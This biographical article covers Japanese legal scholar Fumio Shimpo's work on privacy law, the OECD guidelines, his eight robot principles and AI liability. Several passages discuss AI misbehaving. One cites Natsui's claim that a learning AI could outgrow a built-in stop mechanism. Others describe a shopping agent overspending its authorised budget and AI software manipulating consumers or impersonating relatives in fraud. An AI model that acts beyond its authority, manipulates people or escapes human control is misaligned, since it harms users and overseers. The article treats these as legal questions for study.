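# Fumio Shimpo's career in information law and robot law

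## Education, academic posts and work on privacy law

Fumio Shimpo is a Japanese legal scholar and a professor in the Faculty of Policy Management at Keio University's Shonan Fujisawa campus, near Tokyo. Keio University's *SHIMPO, Fumio* lists his fields as constitutional law, cyber-law and robot law. He began in information law, which covers how information is collected, used, protected and circulated. For about fifteen years after his doctorate, he worked mostly on privacy. Since about 2014 he has tried to establish robot law as a field of study in Japan. He uses the term for the legal questions that robots, AI and networked devices raise across all branches of law.

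Privacy law and robot law overlap because a robot that uses cameras and microphones to find its way around a house also collects personal data. Much of Shimpo's privacy research already dealt with technologies such as biometric identification, smartphones, cloud computing and "life-logs", which are continuous digital records of a person's daily activities. In a 2025 article, summarized in Keio University's *SHIMPO, Fumio*, he describes the history of information law as a series of technologies (computers, the internet, social networks and smartphones, then AI), each of which raised its own legal problems. He argues that this history can guide the law's response to the next technology.

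In 1980 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, issued a short list of non-binding principles, and Japan's data protection statutes followed. Shimpo also had this list as a model when he proposed eight principles for robots in October 2015, while vice-chair of the OECD working party on privacy. Judging by his lectures, he turned to robots fairly suddenly. The talks listed in Keio University's *Presentations* from late 2010 to May 2014 deal with privacy legislation, the OECD's revision of its guidelines and Japan's national identification number, and none of their titles mentions a robot.

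### From economics to a chair at Keio

Shimpo studied economics for his first degree, at Hosei University in Tokyo, from April 1990 to March 1994. He then took a master's course (1994–1996) and a doctoral course (1996–1999) at Komazawa University, also in Tokyo, in public law, which governs relations between the state and individuals.

Komazawa awarded him the doctorate in March 1999 for a thesis whose title translates as "A Substantive Study of the Right to Privacy: A New Perspective in Constitutional Law". The thesis is about what the right to privacy protects under the constitution. This is still debated in Japan because the constitution of 1947 contains no explicit right to privacy. Courts and scholars derive the right mainly from Article 13, which requires respect for people as individuals and protects their life, liberty and pursuit of happiness. Because that wording is so broad, they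 have to work out most of the right's content through interpretation.

From March 1999 to March 2001 he was a researcher at the Research Institute of Telecommunication and Economics. He taught part-time at Himeji Dokkyo University for a few months in 2000, at Nishogakusha University from 2001 to 2003, and at Meiji University from 2001 to 2015. From November 2001 to October 2002 he worked in the privacy office of JIPDEC, the foundation that runs PrivacyMark, a seal for companies whose handling of personal data meets a Japanese industrial standard.

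Shimpo's job at JIPDEC lasted a year, but he worked with the PrivacyMark seal for much longer. According to Keio University's *Committee Experiences*, he sat on PrivacyMark review boards at several trade associations, including those for information services, market research and cram schools. The earliest of these roles began in July 2001, and all of them ended in March 2018. He also joined the committee that redrafted the underlying standard in 2004–2006 and chaired the committee that redrafted it again in 2016–2017. He therefore had long experience of checking organisations against a written standard before he proposed anything similar for AI.

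The best evidence for the next part of his career is *新保 史生*, his entry in KAKEN, the database of Japan's main public research grants. It lists him at the University of Tsukuba from fiscal 2005 to fiscal 2009, as an associate professor in library, information and media studies, and at Keio from fiscal 2009, at first in the same rank. (The Japanese fiscal year starts in April.) The date of his promotion to full professor is unclear, but fiscal 2013 is the most likely year. The database lists him as a full professor for fiscal 2013 to 2015 but also as an associate professor in fiscal 2014. Its career history comes from the records of individual grants, and Shimpo was working on two in 2014, so one of them may have carried an old title.

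Shimpo led three grant-funded privacy projects in this period. The first, at Tsukuba from 2005 to 2007, dealt with biometric authentication and the protection of personal information. It overlapped with his practical work as vice-chair of a Foreign Ministry committee on chip passports in 2004–2005 and as a member of an international standards group on biometrics from 2005 to 2013. In the last project, from 2012 to 2014, he worked on a theory of the right to privacy suited to a networked society and on the use of privacy-protecting technology.

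The project in between, from 2009 to 2011, was the most visibly connected to policy. Shimpo used 4.42 million yen to compare how different legal systems use privacy impact assessments, in which an agency examines how an information system would affect privacy before building or altering it. Japan was then designing a national identification number, now known as My Number, and it adopted an assessment of this kind. Agencies that use the numbers evaluate their own safeguards and publish the result, as the Personal Information Protection Commission's *令和７年度年次報告* (2026) describes. Shimpo has said that his research supported the government's recommendation. He was also a member of the Cabinet Secretariat's subgroup on the assessment in 2011–2012, so the research's influence is hard to separate from his own.

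### What Japanese data protection law consists of

Shimpo described the whole system for foreign readers in *Privacy and Data Protection Law in Japan*, a 248-page book that Kluwer Law International published in August 2023. In his summary in Keio University's *新保 史生*, he says a reader has to consider court decisions, statutes and guidelines together.

The court decisions belong to tort law, under which a person who suffers a wrong can sue the wrongdoer for damages. Shimpo finds in them the influence of William Prosser, an American law dean who sorted the privacy cases of the United States into four wrongs:

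- intruding on someone's solitude or private affairs
- making embarrassing private facts public
- publicly placing someone in a false light
- using someone's name or likeness for one's own benefit

Prosser wrote this scheme into the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential digest of American case law. The landmark Japanese case would fall under the disclosure of private facts. A politician sued Yukio Mishima over *After the Banquet*, a novel with a character modelled on the politician, and the Tokyo District Court ruled in the plaintiff's favour on 28 September 1964. The court asked whether readers could take the material for facts of the plaintiff's private life, whether an ordinary person would want it kept private, and whether the public already knew it.

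Under tort law, a judge can compensate someone for a disclosure that has already happened, but a firm with a million customer records needs to know beforehand what it may do with them. Japan was slow to legislate for this. Its first act on personal information came eight years after the OECD's guidelines and covered only administrative organs. Private businesses followed guidelines voluntarily, as part of their compliance work, until the Act on the Protection of Personal Information of 2003. In 2021 the legislature merged three separate acts, for business, national agencies and incorporated public bodies, and put the whole system under one regulator. Osaka Prefecture's *個人情報保護法の改正について* (2021) summarises this change.

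Shimpo stresses the guidelines most, and his book quotes them at length. Both administrative organs and private organisations issue them. He argues that officials use them to interpret the act and to decide how to enforce it, so in practice they contain the specific criteria for compliance, and a foreign lawyer who took them for friendly advice would be mistaken. For example, the act obliges a business that hands data to a contractor to exercise "necessary and appropriate" supervision, which gives a manager little guidance on its own. According to the Personal Information Protection Commission's *個人情報の保護に関する法律等の一部を改正する法律 政令・規則の整備に向けた基本的な考え方（案）について②* (2026), the business must choose a suitable contractor, sign a proper contract and keep track of how the contractor handles the data.

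In 2004 Shimpo served on the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry's committee for its guidelines on the new act, and in 2004–2005 on the Financial Services Agency's study group for the financial sector. He served again for several of the ministry's later revisions.

The force of the guidelines depends partly on enforcement, which was weak for a long time. Katsuya Uga, a leading scholar of administrative law, complained in an interview, BUSINESS LAWYERS's *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正* (2026), that regulators hardly ever issued binding orders under the act because the legal threshold was so high. They had issued only one emergency order in twenty years. This suggests that the guidelines worked more through official advice and caution than through compulsion. It does not refute Shimpo's account, since companies may well comply without an order. An amendment passed on 10 July 2026 lowers the threshold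 for orders.

### The OECD guidelines

The OECD's 1980 guidelines bind no state. Their core is a set of eight principles for anyone who holds personal data. In plain words:

1. Collection limitation: collect data within limits, by lawful and fair means, and where appropriate with the person's knowledge or consent.
2. Data quality: keep only data that are relevant to the purpose, and keep them accurate, complete and up to date as far as the purpose requires.
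3. Purpose specification: state the purpose no later than the moment of collection, and stick to it or to something compatible with it.
4. Use limitation: do not disclose or use the data for anything else unless the person consents or the law authorises it.
5. Security safeguards: take reasonable precautions against loss, unauthorised access, destruction, alteration and disclosure.
6. Openness: be open about practices and policies, so that people can find out what data exist, what they are for and who controls them.
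7. Individual participation: let people learn whether data about them exist, see those data, challenge them and, if the challenge succeeds, have them corrected or erased.
8. Accountability: whoever controls the data answers for following the other principles.

Most of these principles also appear in modern privacy statutes. They don't refer to any specific technology, which helps explain how they outlasted the mainframe computers of 1980. When the OECD revised the guidelines in July 2013, it kept the eight principles and added material on putting them into practice, such as privacy management programmes and notice of security breaches.

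During that revision, Shimpo was a vice-chair of the OECD's Working Party on Information Security and Privacy, later renamed the Working Party on Security and Privacy in the Digital Economy. He held the post from October 2009 to December 2016. Masao Horibe, an older scholar of information law, had been a vice-chair from 1996 to 2008, according to Privacy Conference 2018's *Masao Horibe*. Shimpo lectured in Tokyo on the draft of the revised guidelines in November 2012 and on the finished text in September 2013. In 2014 he, Horibe and a third author published a book on the guidelines' thirty-year history and their future.

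In 2003 Shimpo received two encouragement awards, one in the social science section of the Telecommunications Advancement Foundation's 18th awards and the other in the first Docomo Mobile Science Awards. In June 2018 the council that organises Japan's information and communications month gave him its award for services to the field, citing his work on international frameworks as vice-chair at the OECD.

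### From adviser to member of the regulator

Shimpo served on many government panels in Japan during these years. From February 2011 to March 2013 he belonged to the Cabinet Secretariat's working group on privacy in the identification number scheme. The group's membership list, *個人情報保護ＷＧ構成員名簿*, also includes Uga and Horibe. He led a communications ministry working group on smartphone users' information from 2012 to 2014, and then chaired a task force on privacy policies for smartphone apps until March 2022. From September 2013 to March 2014 he sat on the government's panel on personal data, which did preparatory work for a major amendment of the act in 2015.

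The Personal Information Protection Commission, Japan's independent data protection authority, was established in January 2016 with Horibe as chairman. In 2018 Shimpo was its Commissioner for International Academic Exchange, according to Privacy Conference 2018's *Dr Fumio Shimpo*. A later profile by CPDP, a conference on privacy and data protection, describes this as a previous post. Keio University lists him as an expert member of the Commission from February 2018 to March 2023, which is probably the same appointment under its Japanese name. Expert members advise the Commission but do not sit on its board, so the English title "Commissioner" can mislead.

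According to the same record, Shimpo became a full member of the Commission in February 2026, for a term ending in January 2031. The Commission supervises companies and public agencies and reports to the Diet, Japan's parliament.

The amendment of July 2026 left the Commission with detailed rules to prepare. Until now a business has generally needed consent to pass personal data to another party or to collect sensitive information such as a person's faith, medical history or criminal record. The amendment drops that requirement for data sharing, and for collecting sensitive information that is already public, where the only purpose is to produce statistics or something that counts as statistics, including some AI development. The parties must publish what they are doing and may not use the data for anything else. A business that shares data also needs a written agreement with the recipient.

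The OECD's use limitation principle has always allowed exceptions by authority of law, and this is one of them. In September 2026 Shimpo published an article in the law journal *Jurist* on the reasoning behind the exception, and on 1 October the Commission's secretariat put forward its approach to the detailed rules. He was explaining as a scholar a provision he was helping to implement as a regulator, and both roles are relevant when reading the article.

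### Positions in 2026

Shimpo was a professor at Keio in fiscal 2026, according to KAKEN, and the university's record lists seminars he taught that year. It also lists him as a member of the Japan Public Law Association and the Information Processing Society of Japan (both since 2007), the Institute of Electronics, Information and Communication Engineers (since 2012), the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (since April 2016) and the Association of Law and Information Systems (since December 2016). As of February 2026 he was also a director of the Law and Computer Society (since 2000) and the Japanese Constitutional Law Society (since 2008).

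Some online profiles still list posts he no longer holds. CPDP's profile lists him as chair of the Association of Law and Information Systems, a post he held from January 2021 to December 2024. *Fumio Shimpo*, a profile from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists the international exchange post as current. He stepped down as editor-in-chief at the Japan Society of Information and Communication Research in June 2025. Since July 2024 he has been on the editorial board of *Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance*, a Cambridge University Press journal. An older version of his Keio University record gives December 2026 as the end of that term.

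## Robot law as a field and the eight principles of 2015

Shimpo gave his clearest account of robot law in July 2018, in a talk to the Consumer Commission, a government advisory body. Near the start of his slides, *AI、ロボット、IoT及びビッグデータの活用における消費者保護をめぐる諸課題について* (2018), he listed some misunderstandings of the field. He said its aim is not to pass a statute called the "Robot Law", which people in industry and research had feared, and its main question is not who pays after an accident. He also declined to start from a demand for absolute safety, because that would discourage research.

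Shimpo uses "robot law" to mean a field of study. In slides from December 2019, he described its subject as robots plus AI plus the internet of things (everyday objects connected to a network). Robot law deals with tangible machines that act with some autonomy, whereas information law deals with intangible information. He dismissed much of the legal writing on AI at the time as an extension of information law with some worries about AI added. He expected the AI boom to end and wondered whether lawyers would then return to robots. The boom continued, and much of his later work deals with AI systems that have no physical body.

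The field also needs a definition of a robot. In a talk in Tokyo in November 2016, Shimpo said that the economy ministry defined a robot as something with sensors, a control system and a drive system, but had factory machines in mind. He compared this with a definition by the American legal scholar Ryan Calo, under which a robot can perceive its surroundings, process what it perceives and act directly on those surroundings. A vacuum cleaner that maps a living room is a robot under Calo's definition, but a chatbot is not, because it doesn't act directly on its surroundings.

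### Why he wanted a separate field

Shimpo's main argument comes from the history of the internet. Insecure computers let intruders steal data and spread viruses, but the damage was mostly digital, and many people regarded it as somebody else's problem. If similar malware infects a household robot or a self-driving car, the intruder controls a machine that can hit a person. In *The Principal Japanese AI and Robot Law*, an English-language paper on Japanese strategy and research towards basic principles, Shimpo (2018) warned that the internet's security problems could return in physical form. He described the AI and robots of the time as tools that operate only as people intend, so his case for re-examining the law depends on what happens once autonomous machines are widespread.

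Shimpo also expected new problems because robots would come into people's surroundings. Unlike a factory robot, which stays behind a fence, a home robot moves around the residents, and its sensors can be used for purposes its designers never planned. Shimpo uses the established term "function creep" for this. He distinguished such risks from the scenario in the film *The Terminator*, where machines turn on humanity of their own accord. He considered that scenario unrealistic for the time being.

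Worry about Japan's commercial position also motivated him. In the 2016 talk he said that Japan led the world in industrial robots and precision parts, but that foreign companies sold many of the drones, smartphones and robot vacuum cleaners that contained those parts. He connected this with the lack of legal debate, but the link is weak because price and software could explain the lost sales just as well. It is easier to accept his more general point, which he repeated in 2018, that whoever writes the rules gains an advantage and that Japanese organisations were much keener to obey rules than to help write them.

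### Building the field

In the 2018 slides, Shimpo begins his history of the field with a session on "robots and social institutions in 202X" at an open research forum of Keio's Shonan Fujisawa campus on 22 November 2014. Two months earlier, the EU-funded project RoboLaw had published guidelines on regulating robots. He regarded RoboLaw as the first attempt to examine the legal problems systematically, though he noted that its researchers had to work from particular cases and did not arrive at a systematic set of guidelines. He later gave the publication of the guidelines as one of his reasons for drafting his own principles.

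On 11 October 2015 Shimpo presented a paper called "Why 'Robot Law'?" at a preparatory meeting for a robot law society. As of July 2018 the society had still not been formed. On 21 May 2016, however, the existing Information Network Law Association set up a robot law study group with Shimpo as its head. The group went on to hold meetings on foreign developments, consumer protection and criminal law.

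In 2016 he announced the field to a wider readership in the journal *Nextcom*, with an eight-page article whose title translates roughly as "The Dawn of Robot Law Studies". The article won the KDDI Foundation's Nextcom paper award in January 2017, according to Keio University's record. That April the foundation also began funding his three-year study of the legal problems of autonomous robots.

The largest step was a project that Shimpo led from November 2016 to October 2019, *法・経済・経営とAI・ロボット技術の対話による将来の社会制度の共創* (roughly, "co-creating future social institutions through dialogue between law, economics, management and AI and robot technology"). The Japan Science and Technology Agency funded it through its institute for research on technology and society. The project brought lawyers and social scientists together with engineers to work out what institutions society would need once robots no longer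 followed a fixed program the way industrial robots do.

Two of the project's themes reflect Shimpo's views on regulation. He believed that Japanese researchers held back even where no rule restricted them because they were unsure what the law allowed, and that clearer rules might free them. He also wanted Japan to take the initiative internationally, and warned that cooperating too readily could let others steal information and know-how. This is a surprisingly competitive view of international rule-making for a former vice-chair of an OECD working party.

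### The eight principles

Shimpo first proposed his principles at the October 2015 meeting and labelled them a tentative draft. He presented them again on 10 September 2016 at an international symposium held by the economy ministry and an industry council on robots. In the November 2016 talk and the 2019 slides, he names the principles but does not define them. The explanations below therefore follow the ordinary meaning of the names and, for the last five, the OECD principles he drew on.

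1. Humanity first: people's interests come before those of the machine or the task it is carrying out.
2. Obedience to order: a robot does what people tell it to do.
3. Secrecy: a robot, and whoever runs it, keeps confidential what it picks up.
4. Use limitation: people use a robot and its data only within set limits.
5. Security safeguards: makers and users protect a robot against intrusion, and protect people against the robot. (The Japanese word covers both security and safety.)
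6. Openness and transparency: people can find out what a robot does and who is behind it.
7. Individual participation: people whom a robot affects can see what it holds about them and challenge it.
8. Accountability: somebody answers for following the other principles.

In the 2019 slides, Shimpo wrote that he had drawn on the OECD's eight privacy principles for his own eight, and that he also had in mind the "singularity", the hypothetical moment when machines overtake human intelligence. Four of his principles have the same English names as the OECD's, and a fifth adds "transparency" to "openness". He replaced the OECD principles on collection limitation, data quality and purpose specification with humanity first, obedience and secrecy.

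Replacing purpose specification creates a problem because use limitation depends on it in the OECD list. Shimpo kept the limit on use but left out the rule for setting it.

He explained that he chose this model because countries all over the world have written the OECD's non-binding principles into their statutes, and he hoped a short list for robots could take the same route. In *Have Our General AI Principles Worked?*, Shimpo (2020) again used the OECD list as his example of non-binding rules that became universal. By then he was arguing for a basic law. He also took the survival of the OECD's principles in the 2013 revision as confirmation that they were universal, which is less convincing. By his own account, the members disagreed over whether to treat privacy as a fundamental right, with the European Union in favour, and the disagreement prevented any expansion of the list. The principles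 seem at least as likely to have survived because the members could not agree on a replacement as because everybody was content with them.

### Asimov's laws and "Robot Law by Design"

The best-known rules for robots are the three laws that the novelist Isaac Asimov set out in *I, Robot* (1950). A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the first two.

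Shimpo calls these laws "thought" and denies that they are law or norms. He wanted something that could have legal effect. His own list had none in 2015, since it was one professor's draft, but he expected that to change. Legislators can turn a principle such as accountability into duties for a manufacturer, with a regulator to enforce them.

Asimov's influence is still visible in the principles of humanity first and obedience, which resemble his first two laws and, like them, describe how a robot behaves. Accountability and openness instead describe the conduct of people and companies. Shimpo's list does not specify who has to follow each principle. A European Parliament committee dealt with the same problem in a draft report of May 2016. It concluded that Asimov's laws should be read as directed at those who design, produce and operate robots, because the laws cannot be converted into machine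 code. Read the same way, Shimpo's obedience principle would require manufacturers to build controllable machines.

In the 2016 talk he also proposed "Robot Law by Design", again as a provisional name. Under this approach, the principles are worked out before robots are in use instead of being added afterwards. It recalls "privacy by design", the practice of building privacy protection into a system from the start, on which he had lectured in 2012. He did not say how an engineer would carry out his proposal, and in both 2018 and 2019 he listed whether a "by design" response is possible at all as a question for research.

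### Testing the list on a household robot

Suppose the owner of a household robot orders it to film a guest secretly. The principle of obedience requires the robot to film, but openness means that the guest should find out, and announcing the recording would break the order. If the guest later asks to see the video and have it deleted, individual participation supports the guest, while obedience supports an owner who wants to keep it. Secrecy protects the guest from strangers who might see the footage, but the owner can also cite it as a reason not to hand over pictures of the inside of the house.

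The principle of humanity first doesn't settle the dispute between the owner and the guest, because both are human. Use limitation might, if filming guests were outside the robot's stated purpose, but the list does not require anyone to state a purpose. Only security safeguards and accountability cause no conflict, because somebody should protect the footage and answer for it whoever prevails.

Shimpo does not rank the principles in the 2016 talk or the 2019 slides. The name "humanity first" suggests that this principle takes priority, but he sets no order among the other seven. Asimov did rank his laws, and under them the robot here would obey and film, unless a loss of privacy counts as an injury.

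The OECD's collection limitation principle would help the guest most, since secret filming is hardly a fair way to collect data. Shimpo was aware of the danger, as his 2018 slides list constant recording by robots' cameras, microphones and sensors among the threats to privacy. Under existing Japanese law, the guest would probably have to sue the owner in tort, because the data protection act regulates businesses and public bodies, not private people filming at home.

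Like Shimpo, the OECD did not rank its principles, and legislatures and courts have resolved the conflicts case by case. But a robot has to respond as soon as it receives an order. If engineers are to build the principles into robots, as Robot Law by Design implies, somebody has to decide the order of priority in advance.

### A survey by branch of law

Shimpo (2017), in *The General Overview of Robot Law by Interdisciplinary Legal Fields*, sorted the problems under constitutional, administrative, civil and criminal law. He doubted that the existing legal system could solve all of them. His slides of 2018 follow the same four branches and, together with the 2016 talk, supply examples:

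- Constitutional law covers privacy, equality, free expression, due process and work. He asked whether a police robot would really be free of racial bias, given that people tend to assume technology is neutral.
- Administrative law covers self-driving cars on public roads, drones and radio frequencies. Self-driving cars have to keep to the speed limit, which is generally 60 km/h on Tokyo's expressways and 40 km/h on one central stretch. He doubted that mixing them with human drivers there would reduce congestion, as their supporters promised.
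- Civil law covers accidents, contracts, consumer protection, intellectual property and medical care. He imagined an "AI Consumer Contract Act" for sales in which an AI uses detailed profiles of its customers. The seller would have to make sure that customers knew they were dealing with an AI, and otherwise a purchase that the AI had talked them into would be void.
- Criminal law covers offences committed with robots and the use of robots by the police. Japan's act on unauthorised computer access applies to someone who breaks into a robot over a network. It does not apply to someone who walks up to the robot and rewrites its program directly.

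The last example is the strongest evidence for his approach. The legislature wrote the act with networked computers in mind, and the gap becomes clear only when someone considers a machine within a visitor's reach in a hallway. But lawmakers could close the gap by amending that one act, without a new field of law, and the same is true of several of the other examples.

### Natsui's objection

Takato Natsui argued in *アシモフの原則の終焉* ("The End of Asimov's Principles", 2017) that robot law can hardly exist as a field of legal doctrine. Natsui was a law professor at Meiji University, where Shimpo had also taught.

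Natsui argues that law is a means of controlling things through norms, so it makes no sense to set norms for something that nobody can control. Japanese and international technical standards define industrial robots to include only controllable machines. Ordinary law is enough for these, because it applies to the people who make, own and manage them. If a robot vacuum cleaner rolls onto a public road and causes a crash, a court can apply the usual rules on damages to its owner. Natsui reviewed damages, intellectual property, contracts and criminal law and found very little that lawyers could not resolve by carefully interpreting existing law.

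Machines that learn and decide for themselves fall outside those standards. Natsui argued that norms cannot work on such machines at all, and that the only new question is whether the machines could have rights and duties, which he left to philosophy. He left some room for robot law in borderline cases, such as industrial robots that gain AI functions beyond those existing rules were written for, provided that the people working on them understand the technical definitions.

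Natsui lists Shimpo's 2016 article among the literature but does not discuss the eight principles. His criticism of Asimov still applies to one of them. He thought a programmer could perhaps build in a ban on harming people, for instance by making a robot that only thinks and never moves, but that a duty to obey is different because no programmer can know in advance every order that every kind of person will give. This is a very demanding standard. An engineer could protect the guest from secret filming without foreseeing any orders, just by making a light come on whenever a camera records.

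He also rejected safety "by design" for fully autonomous AI. He wrote that a built-in stop mechanism will certainly fail, because a system that keeps learning may one day become far more capable than the people giving it commands. His reason supports only the weaker claim that the mechanism may fail. But the worry is still serious for Robot Law by Design, which depends on a machine continuing to behave as designed.

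Shimpo cited Natsui's translation of a European Parliament resolution on robots in 2018 and recommended his other translations in 2019, but he did not answer the objection in either set of slides. Their views are closer on some points than they appear. Shimpo did not want a separate statute, he sorted his problems under the existing branches of law, and in 2018 he still described robots as tools that follow human intentions. If that description is right, norms for the people behind the robots are enough, as Natsui said. Natsui's argument is therefore strong against robot law as a separate body of doctrine, but much weaker against it as a research programme for finding gaps like the one in the computer access act. Natsui left to philosophers the question of whether a machine could itself hold rights and duties, but Shimpo had already presented it to his audience in November 2016 as a question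 for lawyers.

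## Who answers for what a machine does

Shimpo denied that compensation for accidents was the main question of robot law, but he saw a gap in the rules. If a machine acting autonomously injures somebody, the victim may struggle to find a person to sue. He raised this problem in the 2016 talk and divided it into parts in the 2018 slides.

### Negligence, defects and software

If a delivery robot learns from experience to cut corners and knocks over a pedestrian, the pedestrian could sue the developer for negligence, but would have to show that the developer could have foreseen the harm. The developer might reply that nobody programmed the robot to cut corners and nobody could have known that it would. Shimpo thought it would be hard to hold developers or manufacturers liable for a decision that an AI made beyond human control.

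Product liability does not depend on carelessness. The pedestrian would have to show that the robot had a defect, meaning that it lacked the safety people can normally expect, and that the defect caused the injury. A faulty brake would be a defect. It is less clear whether a robot is defective if all its parts worked as designed but it learned unsafe behavior after the sale. Shimpo also doubted that a manufacturer could take precautions against every defect in an AI-controlled product.

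Japan's product liability act covers only tangible goods, so a victim cannot use it if the harm comes from software alone, such as a program that gives bad financial advice. In 2016 Shimpo concluded that existing law probably could not solve the problem of autonomous decisions.

He seems to overstate the difficulty with negligence. In the same slides he wrote that an evolving AI is very likely to produce unexpected results. A company that knows this can foresee that its robot will sometimes hurt people, even if it can't predict the exact movement, and a court could find the company negligent for skimping on tests. The gap for pure software is harder to dismiss because it follows from the wording of the act.

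Shimpo also asked how far the developer of an autonomous robot would be criminally liable if the robot took part in a crime. His precedent was Winny, a file-sharing program that many people in Japan used to copy films and music illegally. Prosecutors charged its developer with aiding copyright infringement, but the courts eventually acquitted him because they could not establish that he had known and accepted that people would very probably use the program in this way. By the same reasoning, a robot developer who knew only that misuse was possible would probably be acquitted.

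### Legal personality for AI

In the 2016 talk, Shimpo suggested that the law might one day treat an AI as a person, as it already treats companies. He called such an AI an "AI person". His reason was unemployment rather than accidents. He expected AI to take over simple work, and he disagreed with the usual advice that people should look for jobs only humans can do. If an AI had rights, he argued, it would also have duties, and he named the three that Japan's constitution places on citizens: to work, to pay tax and to have children educated. Work would then still be taxed after a company replaced its staff with AI.

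This is a weak argument for legal personality, because the legislature could tax the company directly. The AI would have no money except what the company gave it, so the company would pay in either case.

Shimpo soon turned to more technical questions. The outline of his November 2017 lecture divides the subject into the capacity to hold rights, the mental capacity to understand a transaction, and the capacity to carry one out alone. People do not acquire all of these at once, so a small child can own a house but cannot sell it.

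In the 2018 slides he applied this to contracts. He asked whether, if an AI were a person but an immature one, its contracts should be invalid without a guardian's consent, like those of a minor. He also asked whether an AI that pretended to be an adult human should lose that protection, as a minor who lies about their age does. Other questions were whether the law should eventually recognise AI as a legal person and whether taxing AI could pay for a basic income. He was clear that for the present a robot is movable property, so people can buy or sell it, but it cannot be a party to the sale. He expected, however, that in some situations people dealing with a robot or an AI would see it as a party.

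His reference point was a February 2017 resolution in which the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, among other options, a special legal status for robots. At least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. The status might also apply when a robot made autonomous decisions or dealt independently with third parties.

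A robot owns nothing, so if the pedestrian wins a case against the delivery robot, she can collect only if somebody has already given it money or insurance. If nobody has, the manufacturer can name the robot as the responsible party and the pedestrian gets nothing. The manufacturer would also have less reason to make the robot safer, even though only the manufacturer can redesign it. The legislature could require the manufacturer to provide the money or insurance without making the robot a legal person.

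Companies also limit what their owners have to pay, but a company normally has assets and human directors, and a court can hold the directors liable for their own wrongdoing. An electronic person would need similar arrangements, which would provide most of the accountability. The European Parliament took the opposite position in an October 2020 resolution on liability for AI, which described AI systems as having no legal personality.

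### When software steers a purchase

Shimpo's imagined "AI Consumer Contract Act" deals with cases where the machine works as the seller intended and nobody is injured. In his example, software profiles a customer's tastes, works out which product to recommend and how, and is likely to make the sale.

The customer's order is legally an offer, which the shop accepts. If the shop had not disclosed the AI beforehand, the imagined act would treat an order that the AI had prompted as a mistake about something essential, and the offer would be void. There would then be no contract, so the customer could return the goods for a refund without having to prove that the shop had lied.

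Japan already had a model for this in a 2001 act that protects people who click the wrong button when shopping online. If a shop gives customers no chance to check an order before they send it, the shop generally cannot object that the customer was grossly careless, and it risks losing the sale.

The example is weak because a notice does not make the software less persuasive. The shop could add one to its order page and keep profiling, and the customer would then be bound by a purchase that the AI had steered just as strongly. Shimpo justified the act by the danger that an AI could manipulate a person's will, but his remedy only helps people who don't know about the AI.

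Still, he had come to take the problem more seriously. In 2016 he divided the effects of AI into harmful conduct, which needed urgent measures, and unpleasant conduct, which included software that gets people to buy things. Less than two years later he was considering whether such sales should be void.

On 26 November 2026 an expert panel of the Consumer Commission, the body for which he prepared the 2018 slides, discussed the outline of a report on how AI influences consumers' decisions, according to 日本時事新聞's *AIが消費者の判断に与える影響、事前の対策を* (2026). The outline emphasises preventive measures that do not depend on consumers noticing harm. This addresses a practical problem with Shimpo's act, since customers who never realise that software steered them will not ask for their money back.

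Consumers may also use their own AI to deal with the seller's. Akira Tokutsu, a professor at Hitotsubashi University, warned the same panel on 5 November that the companies that provide or sponsor such an assistant may have different interests from its user, according to 日本時事新聞's *「AI対AI」時代の消費者保護* (2026). The customer could then get biased advice from both the seller's AI and their own.

### The panel on AI agents

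On 24 November 2026, ten years to the day after Shimpo's talk, another government panel held its first meeting at the Digital Agency. Its tasks include working out who is liable for the acts of AI agents, programs that carry out several steps on a simple instruction. Joji Shishido, a professor at the University of Tokyo, chairs the 12-member panel, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* (2026).

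The panel belongs to a council on AI and digital reform that first met on 22 October, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *ＡＩ・デジタル改革推進会議* (2026). Experts at that meeting had already asked the government to clarify who is bound by a contract made by an AI agent, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI改革会議の初会合議事録、有識者9人の発言判明* (2026).

The Digital Agency gave the panel a worked example, which 日本時事新聞's *AIが予算超えの注文をしたら誰の責任か* (2026) summarises. A customer tells a shopping agent to buy one pair of earphones for no more than 20,000 yen and authorises it to pay. The agent orders a pair for 50,000 yen, and a shop accepts the order. One company developed the ordering function and another provides the agent. The agency listed possible duties for each of them:

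- The developer should design the function properly.
- The provider should design the service properly and explain it to users.
- The customer should look after the login and the agent's permissions, and check individual purchases.

It did not say who should pay.

If a human assistant had overspent like this, the Civil Code would largely determine who was responsible. An agent who acts within their authority binds the person they represent. An agent who exceeds it can still bind that person if the other side had good reason to believe the agent had the authority. The shop received what looked like a normal order with valid payment, so it would have a fair case against the customer. But these rules assume that the agent is a person rather than an AI.

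Legal personality would remove that obstacle but would not settle who bears the loss. If the shop had no good reason to trust the agent, it would normally have a claim against the agent personally. But an AI with no assets could not pay, which is also the objection to the electronic person.

The agency's papers start from the premise that people bear final responsibility. The panel will look at when a contract is valid, how to compensate victims, whether the product liability act could apply, and what part insurance and accident investigations should play. It will also consider identification systems and activity logs, because outsiders can rarely see how an AI reached a decision, which makes it hard for victims to prove what caused their loss. Akihisa Shiozaki, the state minister for digital transformation, told the meeting that the aim was to avoid a "vacuum of responsibility".

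The agency planned a second meeting for 3 December. The work on liability will continue into 2027, and a report could come as early as June. The government is now considering the question Shimpo was asking in 2016, but it has started from a different answer than the one he suggested then.

### Dangerous machines and autonomous weapons

In the 2016 talk, Shimpo asked his audience to distinguish realistic threats from unrealistic ones. He called the *Terminator* scenario unrealistic for the time being, but said that misuse of AI and loss of control over it could become threats immediately and needed study.

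In the 2018 slides, Shimpo's example of misuse was a telephone fraud in which an AI analyses large amounts of data about its target and then convincingly imitates a relative who needs money. His example of loss of control was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting offensive messages in 2016. He worried that such a system might defame people or spread rumours, which is a much narrower idea of lost control than an AI resisting its operators.

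In the same slides he added a question mark to his dismissal of the *Terminator* scenario and wrote next to it that lethal autonomous weapons were a real threat. These weapons can select and attack targets without a human decision about each attack.

Shimpo's January 2020 paper, *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS) Confronting the Robot Law Perspectives*, surveys the humanitarian law that applies to these weapons, the legal and ethical questions about regulating them, and the talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It traces those talks from informal meetings of experts to a formal group of government experts and its proposed guiding principles.

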